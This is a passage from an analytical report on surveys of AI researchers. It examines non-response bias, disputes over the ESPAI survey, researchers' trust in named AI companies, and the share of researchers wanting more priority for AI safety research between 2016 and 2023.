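This may not matter much for ESPAI's main purpose, because most of these characteristics had no clear relation to people's forecasts. It matters more for questions about trust. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A sample with too few company staff would therefore make researchers as a whole look more critical than they are.

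Checks like these can compare respondents and non-respondents only on details that organisers can look up. Two doctoral students at the same university with the same number of citations would look identical, even if one of them answered because she was angry with OpenAI.

### How far the missing answers could move a result

Readers can calculate the largest error that non-response could cause. Pew had a response rate of 13%, and 55% of respondents lacked confidence in companies. At those rates, 130 of 1,000 experts would answer, and about 72 of those would lack confidence. The views of the other 870 are unknown, so the share of all 1,000 who lack confidence could be anywhere from 7% (72 people), if all 870 have confidence, to 94% (942 people), if none do.

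In general, if a share *r* of the people on the list answer, and a share *a* of those who answer hold some opinion, the share of the whole list that holds it is

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*,

where *b* is the unknown share among people who did not answer. Setting *b* to 0 and then to 1 gives the worst-case bounds. The distance between them is always 1 − *r*, here 87 points, however many people the organisers invite. A survey ten times the size with the same response rate would have the same bounds.

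Nobody believes the extremes of the range, but a reader can narrow it only by assuming something about the people who did not answer. The table shows how much several assumptions would narrow it.

| Assumption about the people who did not answer | Share of the whole list lacking confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 94% |
| They are no more critical than those who answered | 7% to 55% |
| They differ from those who answered by at most 20 points | 38% to 72% |
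| They differ by at most 10 points | 46% to 64% |
| They hold the same views | 55% |

Newspapers that report "55% of AI experts" are using the last row, usually without noticing.

By the same calculation, the claim "Most experts lack confidence in companies" would be false if 49% of non-respondents lacked it, only 6 points fewer than among respondents. "At least a quarter of experts lack confidence" is much safer, because it would be false only if the figure among non-respondents were about 20% or lower, well under half the figure among respondents.

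Information about employers can narrow the range further. Suppose that company staff were as under-represented in Pew's survey as they were in ESPAI. They made up 21% of Pew's respondents, so they would make up about 34% of the non-respondents (21 ÷ 0.61). If the university group's share were 13 points lower to match, and if people in each group thought like their colleagues who answered, the overall figure would fall from 55% to between 52% and 53%. This small correction would remove about half of the majority's lead. The assumption about colleagues may not hold for company staff, because an employee with serious doubts about her employer may well prefer not to put them in a survey, even an anonymous one.

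Organisers could replace some of these assumptions with data by going back to the people who did not answer. They might telephone a random 200 of them and offer each $200 to take part. Suppose that 120 then answer and that 45% of these lack confidence. Depending on the views of the 80 who still do not answer, between 27% and 67% of all non-respondents lack it, and the bounds for the whole list shrink from 7–94% to 31–65%, before allowing for chance error in such a small sample. The payments would total $24,000, about a quarter of what ESPAI's organisers paid respondents. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, suggests a similar approach in AI Impacts' FAQ, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and estimate how far that changes the results.

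### Why Pew speaks only for its respondents

The 12% response rate among Pew's experts probably doesn't explain its caution about them, because its survey of the public, which it presents as representative of US adults, has a lower rate. Of the standing panel members Pew invited, 91% answered, but the cumulative response rate is 3% once everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it is counted. At that rate, the worst-case bounds for the share of the public lacking confidence in companies would run from about 2% to 99%.

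Pew knows more about the people who are missing. It recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, and official statistics describe the whole adult population by age, education, race and other traits. If too few young men answer, McClain and colleagues can give more weight to those who did. They must still assume that young men who answer resemble those who do not, but this kind of assumption is easier to believe within many small groups than for the whole country at once.

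Without such statistics for AI experts, the researchers could not tell whether company staff were underrepresented at 21%, or by how much, so they did not weight the answers. They published a margin of error of 3.1 points, but the 6,850 people who never opened the questionnaire are a larger source of uncertainty.

### The dispute over ESPAI

ESPAI has attracted more criticism than the other three surveys, mainly because newspapers covered its figures on human extinction so heavily. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several researchers. Grace answered some there and more in the 2025 FAQ.

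Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received an invitation, read the questions and declined. He objected that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some, for example, ask people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions on extinction did not say how it would happen.

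Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the questionnaire covers much more than extinction. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She adds that people who disliked the questions would have given up partway, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished.

The drop-out rate counters the suspicion that sceptics left and alarmed people stayed. But it does not address Dietterich's complaint about what the questions take for granted. People can finish a questionnaire they consider slanted, as van Erven did, and their answers are still counted with everyone else's.

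Dietterich's refusal also suggests that researchers who share his opinions may not start the survey at all. Grace points to the invitation, which described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people who did not know the survey was about risk could hardly have declined for that reason. But the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so the subject was not completely hidden. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Another 492 people, 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. Even if all of them left in protest, their absence could have shifted the results only moderately.

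Pew instead rewrote its invitation to emphasise the importance of the topic. That may raise the response rate, but it probably appeals most to people with strong opinions. For a survey about trust in AI companies, a vague invitation seems better, and the organisers can make up for its dullness by paying people to respond.

AI Impacts can fairly say that committed activists did not produce the survey's median estimate of a 5% risk of extinction or something similarly severe. Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined to promote a cause, yet their median estimate was also 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal".

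A designer should not assume that the result of the same check would carry over to a question about companies. Dropping some respondents changes a percentage much more easily than a median, which is especially stable when many people give the same round number. If 55% of respondents distrust AI companies, and the most committed tenth of the sample are all among them, leaving out that tenth lowers the figure to 50%. The organisers would have to repeat the check on the trust question, for example by asking how closely people follow news about the companies and reporting the results for those who hardly follow it.

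Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the list of venues because it leaves out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on fairness and ethics in AI. Grace and her colleagues had expanded the list partly to answer earlier complaints that their sample was too small to represent the field. They found that researchers from the added venues gave similar forecasts to those from the original venues. But all the added venues are technical, so this is weak evidence of what ethicists would forecast.

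Both ethics conferences are far smaller than NeurIPS, so adding their authors would probably change ESPAI's overall figures very little. Mitchell's point is stronger for a survey on whether companies put ethics first, because omitting these conferences would leave out the people who study that question. Pew included both conferences. A designer could do the same and report the ethics authors' answers separately, so that readers can see whether specialists judge companies more or less harshly than other researchers do.

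Mitchell had also received an invitation and ignored it, as she usually does with requests from strangers. She suspected that junior people were more likely to answer because they get less email. The comparison with non-respondents supports her, since heavily cited authors answered less often. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to expectations of extremely bad outcomes. Nobody has checked whether seniority affects trust in companies, though a student who hopes to work for one may view them differently from a tenured professor.

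The last group of critics looked at the survey's funding. ESPAI's 2023 round received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it treats advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI feel the focus on this threat comes at the expense of other problems.

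Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money went to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please the funders.

This is a reasonable answer to an accusation of rigging, but it is less convincing on the choice of subject. A funder who worries about extinction will tend to support people who want to ask about it, so the resulting survey can cover extinction at length and copyright, for example, only briefly, without anyone distorting anything.

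Open Philanthropy helped fund both ESPAI and the 2019 researcher survey, so anyone who discounts ESPAI for its funding has the same reason to doubt the 2019 survey. The Minerva Research Initiative, a US Department of Defense programme, also helped fund the 2019 survey, yet the researchers who answered reported low trust in the US military. One example does not prove that sponsors never influence results, but it suggests that readers will learn more from the questionnaire than from the list of funders.

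### ESPAI and the UCL survey

The ESPAI and UCL teams have criticised each other. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI treats AI researchers as if their expertise gave them special knowledge of the future, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. She also thinks it useful to know that many researchers are worried, since people have often claimed that none are.

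The objection about special knowledge also applies to questions about companies, including those in the UCL survey. Few researchers see companies make decisions, so their answers are much better evidence of the companies' reputation among researchers than of how the companies behave.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace calls the UCL survey worse than ESPAI in most relevant ways, despite being 53% larger. She cites its response rate of 4%, compared with ESPAI's 15%. She also complains that the UCL team was not transparent about how it selected its population, apparently threw out 20% of completed questionnaires, and reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

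Her comparison of response rates is somewhat unfair. Her 4% for UCL counts only the responses it analysed, as a share of everyone it invited, while her 15% for ESPAI counts anyone who answered at least one question, as a share of working addresses. If both rates count completed questionnaires as a share of all addresses, ESPAI's is still clearly higher, but about two and a half times UCL's rather than nearly four times.

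Her complaint about transparency is partly right. O'Donovan and colleagues do not say whether the 43,325 papers were all the papers in the four subject classes or a selection, and they call their approach a "purposive, convenience" sample. But they do name the classes and the dates, and they randomly chose whom to invite from their list.

The missing fifth has a more innocent explanation than Grace's wording might suggest. The team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, and 1,058 of the 5,318 evidently had not. The team could hardly have used their answers ethically. Still, it is odd that so many people could finish without giving consent, and a survey designer can avoid this loss by making the consent question compulsory before the first page.

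Grace's criticism about non-response bias is right. The UCL team sent two reminders, offered no payment and published no comparison with the people who did not answer, although it accepts that its respondents were probably somewhat self-selected. It could still make that comparison, because it knows which papers put each person on its list. Looking up the employers of a few hundred people from the whole list would show whether 77% of respondents came from universities and research organisations because of who posts on arXiv or because of who had time to answer.

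## What researchers answered about trust in companies

Two of the four main surveys asked researchers how much they trust AI companies. The 2019 researcher survey covered ten named firms, and the Pew expert survey covered US companies as a group. University staff and students dominated both samples, which matters a lot for the Pew result but hardly at all for the 2019 one.

### Ratings of ten companies in 2019

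Zhang and colleagues collected trust ratings from 434 of their 524 respondents in September and October 2019. Because each person saw only some of the organisations, between 99 and 134 people rated each company. A rating of 0 meant no trust at all, 1 not too much, 2 a fair amount and 3 a great deal. The margins of error in the table are 1.96 times the published standard errors.

| Organisation | Type | Average trust | Margin of error | Ratings |
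|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organisations such as AAAI | Non-governmental | 2.12 | ±0.12 | 104 |
| An AI research body similar to CERN | Intergovernmental | 2.08 | ±0.12 | 114 |
| European Union | Intergovernmental | 1.98 | ±0.12 | 114 |
| Partnership on AI | Consortium | 1.89 | ±0.12 | 103 |
| United Nations | Intergovernmental | 1.74 | ±0.16 | 122 |
| OpenAI | US company | 1.50 | ±0.16 | 113 |
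| Microsoft | US company | 1.43 | ±0.14 | 118 |
| DeepMind | UK company owned by Google's parent | 1.37 | ±0.18 | 99 |
| Google | US company | 1.35 | ±0.14 | 131 |
| Government of the country where the respondent does research | Government | 1.33 | ±0.16 | 100 |
| Apple | US company | 1.05 | ±0.14 | 117 |
| US government | Government | 0.94 | ±0.14 | 113 |
| Amazon | US company | 0.88 | ±0.12 | 108 |
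| Tencent | Chinese company | 0.69 | ±0.12 | 116 |
| Facebook | US company | 0.58 | ±0.12 | 104 |
| Alibaba | Chinese company | 0.57 | ±0.10 | 131 |
| Baidu | Chinese company | 0.50 | ±0.10 | 134 |

The order of the top four companies means little, because OpenAI led Google by 0.15 points and chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.21 between two groups of this size. Facebook's rank is much more certain, because it scored 0.30 points below Amazon, the next lowest US company. Respondents trusted Facebook about as little as they trusted the three Chinese companies.

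No company reached 2, the score for a fair amount of trust, and OpenAI's 1.50 was only the midpoint of the scale. The organizations that scored around 2 had little power over AI at the time. An AI equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was only an idea, so respondents had no past conduct to judge it by. This probably explains some of its lead over Google.

The questionnaire described the Partnership on AI as a consortium of tech companies, academics and civil society groups. Respondents rated it 1.89, well above any single company. Perhaps they minded companies' involvement in AI less than one company acting alone, though the survey did not ask them why.

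Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure whether people expected each organisation to act with benevolence and integrity, so the scores are closer to a judgment of motives than the word "trust" suggests. A low score could still reflect doubts about competence.

The team published average ratings but not the share of respondents who chose each option, so readers can't tell what percentage of researchers distrusted Facebook. The averages do show that at most 29% had at least a fair amount of trust in it. Facebook's average was 0.58, and the share answering 2 ("a fair amount") or higher would be largest if everyone had answered either 0 or 2, in which case 29% would have answered 2. The same calculation gives a maximum of 75% for OpenAI and 49% for all ratings of companies together, so more than half of those ratings were below "a fair amount".

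Zhang and colleagues replaced "I don't know" and missing answers with an overall average. This probably pulled the companies' scores closer together and made the margins of error look smaller than they should be. The effect would be largest for companies that many respondents did not know, but the trust tables do not show how many answered "I don't know".

### "Moderate trust" and an average of 0.98

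In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report "moderate trust in most Western tech companies". Their tables give an average of 0.98 for "tech companies", just below "not too much trust". Both findings come from the same ratings, though they may seem to conflict.

The 0.98 is the average of all 1,171 ratings of the ten companies. About a third of those were ratings of Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, and these ratings lowered the average. Other selections of companies give quite different averages.

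| Companies included | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba | 0.58 |
| All ten | 0.98 |
| The seven Western companies | 1.18 |
| The Western companies except Facebook | 1.27 |
| OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google | 1.41 |

"Moderate" is a fair description of the last row, which is a little under halfway between "not too much" and "a fair amount". It somewhat overstates trust in Apple and overstates trust in Amazon even more. Amazon scored lower than the US government, whose score the paper describes as relatively low. A one-sentence summary of the survey could be that researchers had middling trust in four Western AI developers and little trust in the other six companies.

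The average of 0.98 is also hard to compare with the public's ratings. The paper sets it beside a score of 1.33 from US adults, which suggests that researchers trusted tech companies much less. But the adults rated "tech companies" as a single item, and that phrase received higher trust ratings than the names of actual firms did. The adults also did not rate any Chinese company.

Both groups rated Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. With the five companies weighted equally, researchers' average rating was 1.06 and the public's was 1.13. Most of the 0.35 gap between the groups therefore came from comparing ratings of different items.

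The public's figures are slightly uncertain because the published tables disagree. The adults answered one question about developing AI and another about managing it, and one table combines the results. That table gives Facebook a score of 0.78, which is too low to be the average of its separate scores, 0.85 and 0.91. Recalculating from the separate scores raises the public's average for the five companies to 1.20 and its score for "tech companies" to 1.38. The gap between researchers and the public on the five companies is then 0.14, still much smaller than the headline comparison implies.

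The public and the researchers differed most over Amazon. US adults trusted it about as much as Google, Apple and Microsoft, while researchers trusted it much less than Google and Microsoft. Both groups trusted Facebook least of the five.

### Where respondents had studied

Zhang and colleagues looked up where respondents had earned their first degrees and compared those who had studied in the United States with those who had studied in China.

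| Country of first degree | Trust in Western companies | Trust in Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.16 | 0.46 |
| China | 1.56 | 1.29 |

National loyalty could explain only part of the result. It fits the largest difference, which was for Tencent, which scored 1.59 among respondents who had studied in China and 0.54 among those who had studied in the US. But loyalty to Chinese companies can't explain why the China group trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, or why it trusted Western companies more than the US group did.

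The China group gave higher scores than the US group mainly to companies and to the Chinese state. It gave slightly lower scores to the US government (1.00 against 1.08) and to the Partnership on AI (1.80 against 2.13). People from different countries may also use rating scales differently, but a tendency to give higher numbers wouldn't fully explain these results, because it would have raised the China group's scores for nearly everything.

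Only 9 to 21 people who had studied in China rated each company, so the combined figures in the table are more reliable than the scores for single firms. The country where respondents worked made no clear difference once the team accounted for education and other characteristics.

Respondents with European first degrees rated Google 1.12 and OpenAI 1.36, compared with 1.61 and 1.76 among those who had studied in Asia. But they rated Microsoft 1.30, close to the 1.36 from those who had studied in North America, so hostility to American firms alone does not explain their ratings.

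A company's average trust rating depends on the nationalities in the sample. A later survey with more Chinese graduates could show a rise in trust even if nobody had changed their mind. Survey organisers should ask where people studied and compare the same groups over time.

### Companies that have changed since 2019

The 2019 ratings are now mainly of historical interest, because several of the companies have changed beyond what respondents could have had in mind.

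OpenAI has changed the most since the survey. During the survey, it was still withholding the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. Researchers who gave OpenAI the highest score of any company were therefore rating a laboratory known for holding a model back. It later released ChatGPT and became one of the largest AI businesses in the world. In October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

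Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team in 2023, so a new survey could not sensibly treat Google and DeepMind as independent organisations. Facebook's parent company has been called Meta since 2021, so if a new survey used that name and found more trust, some of the increase might be due to the name.

In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse images. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 59% of respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Someone who trusted Google in 2019 partly because of the Maven decision might well answer differently today.

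Some of the most important companies are missing from the 2019 survey. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* gives US usage figures for seven chatbots, and three of them (Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Character.ai) come from companies founded after the survey.

Respondents would also interpret the question differently now. In 2019, it took some imagination to suppose that OpenAI could strongly shape advanced AI, but now it can. Even repeating the survey with identical wording and the same respondents would compare reactions to a hypothetical situation with reactions to a real one.

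### Confidence in US companies in 2024

In the more recent Pew surveys, McClain and colleagues found that 55% of AI experts and 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies. Among the public, the share was nearly the same for Republicans (60%) and Democrats (59%).

The 2019 and 2024 surveys asked about different firms, used different wording and scales, and reached different kinds of respondents, so their results are compatible with stable opinion or a substantial change in either direction. In the 2019 survey, the closest match to Pew's experts is the group of respondents who did most of their research in the US. Their ratings of the six US companies average about 1.22, a little above "not too much trust". In 2024, "not too much" was also the most common answer among Pew's experts, chosen by 39%.

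Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. There were about 670 respondents in the first group and 210 in the second, so the 21-point gap has a margin of error of between 7 and 8 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Even so, 39% of the company staff who answered doubted that companies, as a group, would act responsibly. Describing academics as worried and industry staff as satisfied would misrepresent this large minority.

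### How the mix of employers changes the result

Because the two groups differ so much, the overall percentage depends on how many of each a survey includes. If *u* is the share of respondents at universities and the rest work at companies, the percentage lacking confidence is

60 × *u* + 39 × (1 − *u*).

A sample of 77% academics and 23% company staff gives 0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 39, or about 55%. This happens to match Pew's published figure, although Pew's sample also included people at non-profits and in government. With 30% academics and 70% company staff, the result falls to about 45%.

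| At universities | At companies | Little or no confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 77% | 23% | 55% |
| 52% | 48% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 45% |
| 0% | 100% | 39% |

The first two rows would support the headline "Most AI experts lack confidence in companies", and the last two would support "Most AI experts do not lack confidence in companies", even though nobody's opinion changes between the rows. The majority lacking confidence disappears when less than about 52% of the sample comes from universities.

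The right mix of respondents depends on which group the claim describes. A claim about people who publish conference papers needs the proportions found in that group. If the claim is about people who build AI systems for a living, the mix needs far more company staff, and the result might be nearer to 45%. "AI experts" could mean either group, so a careful report would give the two percentages separately and show how they combine into the total.

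The reweighted estimate of 45% relies heavily on the roughly 210 company staff who answered, so its margin of error is about 5 points. Reweighting also doesn't correct for any difference in views between company staff who answered and those who didn't.

In the 2019 survey, by contrast, the mix of employers hardly affects the average. Across the ten companies, respondents in academia gave an average of 1.02 and those in industry gave 0.92. A sample with 77% academics would have averaged about 1.00, and one with 30% about 0.95. The small difference also runs the other way, with industry researchers slightly *less* trusting. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which also took education and other characteristics into account, type of workplace had no clear effect.

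### Why company staff might be more confident

Pew's experts at companies may be more confident for several reasons, and each has a different consequence for how much weight their answers deserve.

Company staff may know more than academics because they can see safety tests, internal reviews and cancelled projects that outsiders never hear about. If this explains the gap between the two groups' answers, the staff's answers are the better evidence and academics are too pessimistic.

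Another possibility is that people think well of their employer because they like their colleagues, own shares or don't want to believe that their work does harm. If so, the academics' answers deserve more weight.

The difference may also have existed before anyone took a job, since researchers who distrust companies can stay at universities and those who do not mind them can take the higher salary. The gap would then reflect how researchers choose employers and would not be evidence of which group is right.

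Finally, the two groups may have been judging different firms. A professor may have had OpenAI and Meta in mind, while an engineer who builds fraud detection for a bank may have thought of her own employer, so the two could give different answers even if they held the same opinion of OpenAI.

Other answers that McClain and colleagues collected help to test these explanations. Company staff were more positive about AI in general. 54% of them were more excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life, compared with 45% of university staff, and 63% expected it to benefit the US over the next 20 years, compared with 55%. General enthusiasm for AI probably explains some but not most of the gap in their views of companies, which is more than twice as large as these gaps of 8 or 9 points. Greater distrust of institutions among academics probably doesn't explain most of it either, since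 they were only 8 points less confident in the government's ability to regulate AI.

In the 2019 survey, where everyone rated the same named companies, industry researchers were no more trusting than academics. They gave Google 1.25, compared with 1.40 from academics, and OpenAI 1.21, compared with 1.55, though the industry figure for OpenAI is based on only 19 ratings. These results are hard to reconcile with loyalty to the industry as a whole. They fit better with Pew's company staff having thought of their own employers, whether out of loyalty or because those were the firms they knew.

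But this evidence is weak. The surveys were five years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. Academics may have lost confidence in companies during that time while company staff did not, which would create a new gap even if the respondents had the same firms in mind. The 2019 industry group was also made up of people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, while Pew included speakers at trade events.

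A new survey could separate the explanations with a few extra questions.

| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge | Confidence among staff who take part in release decisions and staff at the same company who do not | Those who take part are more confident |
| Loyalty | Ratings of the respondent's own employer and of two named competitors | Staff rate their own employer higher than competitors' staff rate it |
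| Self-selection | Confidence among doctoral students before they choose a job, and again two years later | Students who later join companies were already more confident |
| Different firms in mind | Ratings of the same named companies by academics and company staff | The gap shrinks or disappears |

The third row requires a panel study, which follows the same people over time. Zhang and colleagues recommended such studies in 2021. In an invented example, 45% of the students who will later join companies lack confidence in them, compared with 60% of those who will stay at universities. Two years later, the figures are 39% and 60%. The gap is now 21 points, but 15 of those existed before anyone changed jobs, so self-selection would explain most of it. The other 6 points appeared after the students joined companies and could come from either knowledge or loyalty.

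Loyalty and inside knowledge are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both can lead people to rate their own employer highly. Comparing staff within one company helps, since they have similar reasons for loyalty but different access to decisions. Surveying former employees would help too, because they keep much of their knowledge after their financial interest has ended. But some of them left because they were unhappy, so the survey organisers should also ask why they left.

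Such comparisons need more company employees than Pew surveyed. Each group needs about 185 people for a 10-point difference between them to exceed the margin of error, and Pew's whole company group was not much larger than that. Privacy is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues did not release individual answers because readers might identify respondents in such a small field. Employees who rate their own company will want the same protection, so organisers should publish results only for groups large enough to keep them anonymous.

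### Surveys since 2024

Researchers do not appear to have answered a question about their trust or confidence in AI companies in any survey conducted in 2025 or 2026. An unpublished or little-known survey may exist, but the latest figures in general use are from autumn 2024.

In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, according to Playtech, nearly four in ten researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. Neither figure measures trust in companies. A researcher may want a slowdown because she thinks the technology is dangerous in anyone's hands, or that competition forces even responsible companies to hurry. The survey had only 103 respondents, so the margin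 of error is nearly 10 percentage points.

Pew has since surveyed the public again, but apparently not the experts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes Americans' views of AI and its rapid progress as leaning negative. The Next Web reports from the same study that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. It dates the survey of 5,119 adults to February 2026, but adds that some of the attitude figures come from earlier polls. The 59% is probably new, because the matching figure for the government rose from 62% to 67%, which suggests Pew asked both questions again.

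The public's steady answer is weak evidence that researchers' views have also stayed the same. Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third to about half, while nearly all of Pew's experts had already used one in 2024. The public may also never hear about the events most likely to change experts' minds, such as a colleague's resignation or a rushed safety test. Pew could find out fairly cheaply whether researchers' views have changed by sending its 2024 question to authors and speakers at the latest editions of the same 21 conferences, and asking which companies they had in mind.

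## What researchers answered about the priority given to safety and ethics

In four surveys since 2016, researchers have said how much priority AI safety research should get. About half wanted it to get higher priority in 2016, and about 70% did in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The question did not mention companies. The UCL survey included questions about industry's influence, duties and training data, but not about the priority industry gives to safety.

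### The share wanting more, 2016 to 2023

| Year | Survey | Answers to the question | Wanted more priority | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ESPAI | 167 | 49% | ±7.6 points |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | At most 524 | 68% | At least ±4 points |
| 2022 | ESPAI | 263 | 68% or 69% | ±5.6 points |
| 2023 | ESPAI | 1,329 | 70% | ±2.5 points |

Sources differ slightly on the 2016 result. Zhang and colleagues give 47%, AI Impacts gives 49%, and the first paper on the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), gives 48%. Each of the 167 respondents accounts for 0.6 percentage points, so the difference amounts to three or four people and probably reflects rounding or data cleaning. For 2022, AI Impacts' results page gives 69%, while the later journal article by Grace and colleagues gives 68%. Comparisons over time are more reliable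 when every figure comes from one source, and the journal article has all three ESPAI rounds.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results, so the latest figure on safety research is more than three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. The journal article published that October includes results only through 2023.

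The full set of answers shows more than the headline share does.

| Priority for AI safety research | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers answering "much more" rose by 19 points, the share answering "about the same" fell by 18, and the share answering "more" did not change. This could have happened without many people moving two steps, if nearly a fifth of researchers moved from "about the same" to "more" and another fifth from "more" to "much more". Researchers who wanted less safety research were a small minority throughout.

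In the 2023 round, 30% of respondents did not ask for safety research to get more priority, including 8% who wanted it to get less. Pillay (2024) nevertheless reported in TIME that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". Some of those who answered "about the same" surely think safety research matters, but the question did not cover that.

### Which years can be compared

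The 2016 and 2022 rounds are the most comparable. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked the question with the same definition, four examples and answer options as the 2022 version, and both surveys drew their participants from NeurIPS and ICML. The share wanting more priority for safety rose by about 20 points between the two rounds, while chance alone could explain a difference of about 9 points.

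The 2023 round can be compared with both, but with slightly more caution, because AI Impacts added four venues and changed the order of some questions. To test a change of wording, it showed half of the respondents the old question and the other half a version with a fifth example of safety research, on finding and reducing bias in AI models to make decisions fair and ethical. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, though their figures do not rule out a difference of about a seventh of one step on the five-step scale.

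That extra example is the part of ESPAI's priority question closest to ethics. Respondents may have already counted work on bias as safety research, or they may have reacted to the word "safety" and skimmed the examples. Either way, the result does not show how much priority they would give ethics on its own, because no version of the question covered it separately.

The 2019 figure does not belong in the same series because the surveys describe safety differently. ESPAI asks about work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, whereas Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions. A company would do much of that anyway, since customers avoid unreliable products. A system that carried out a reckless operator's wishes could also fit the definition quite well. A researcher who thinks long-term risk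 is overblown could have answered "less" in 2016 and "more" in 2019 without changing her mind. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 47% in 2016 with 68% in 2019 could not establish a rise by itself, because the two surveys used different definitions. The 2022 survey established one by using the 2016 wording and getting about the same result as 2019. It is still unclear when the rise happened. If both definitions would have drawn the same answers, opinion shifted before autumn 2019 and then stayed about level. If the 2019 definition attracted extra support, some or all of the rise came later.

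Nearly all of the rise in the share of researchers wanting more priority came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In the fourteen months between those rounds, the share rose by only 1 or 2 points, and chance could account for a change of 6. The events of 2023 may still have affected researchers' views, because the question was relative to the current level of priority, which they may have thought had risen.

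### Changed minds or new people

The share of researchers who want more safety research could have risen without anyone changing their mind, because the field was growing fast. The organisers contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022, even though they left some authors to another survey in 2022. Suppose that a quarter of the 2022 respondents had been in the field in 2016, and that 49% of them still wanted more safety research. For the total to reach 69%, 76% of the newcomers would have to want it too. That is high but quite possible, since they chose the field when its risks were already a common topic.

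AI Impacts collected data that could settle this, because in 2022 it also invited everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and asked them the same questions again. Its summary of the 2022 results does not report this group's answers separately. Comparing the same people's answers in 2016 and 2022 would be a valuable addition to this series, even if the group turned out to be small.

Answers to another ESPAI question moved in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the rise is peculiar to one question. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may pursue a badly specified goal with very harmful results, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then rated how valuable it is to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI.

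| Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | About two thirds | 82% | 86% |
| At least as valuable to work on as other problems | About a third | 60% | 70% |

The figure in the second row rose even faster than the demand for safety research. But both results come from the same samples, so a change in who replied could have raised both.

### What safety research would compete with

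The priority question includes no trade-off. Answers were much more evenly divided on the question about Russell's problem, which includes a comparison. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 31% thought the problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, 39% as valuable and 30% less valuable. Russell's problem is only one part of safety research, and someone may rank it low and still want much more work on another part, such as interpretability. Still, 70% wanted more safety research in general, and the contrast suggests that fewer would if the question included a trade-off.

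O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey that gave 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence a starker choice, between designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. Of the respondents, 77% put the balance of risk and benefit first. They were stating their own priorities, so the result is not necessarily a rebuke to the companies that have made general intelligence their goal, and those companies would say that they are doing both. The winning option is also hard to argue against, because "acceptable" already implies approval.

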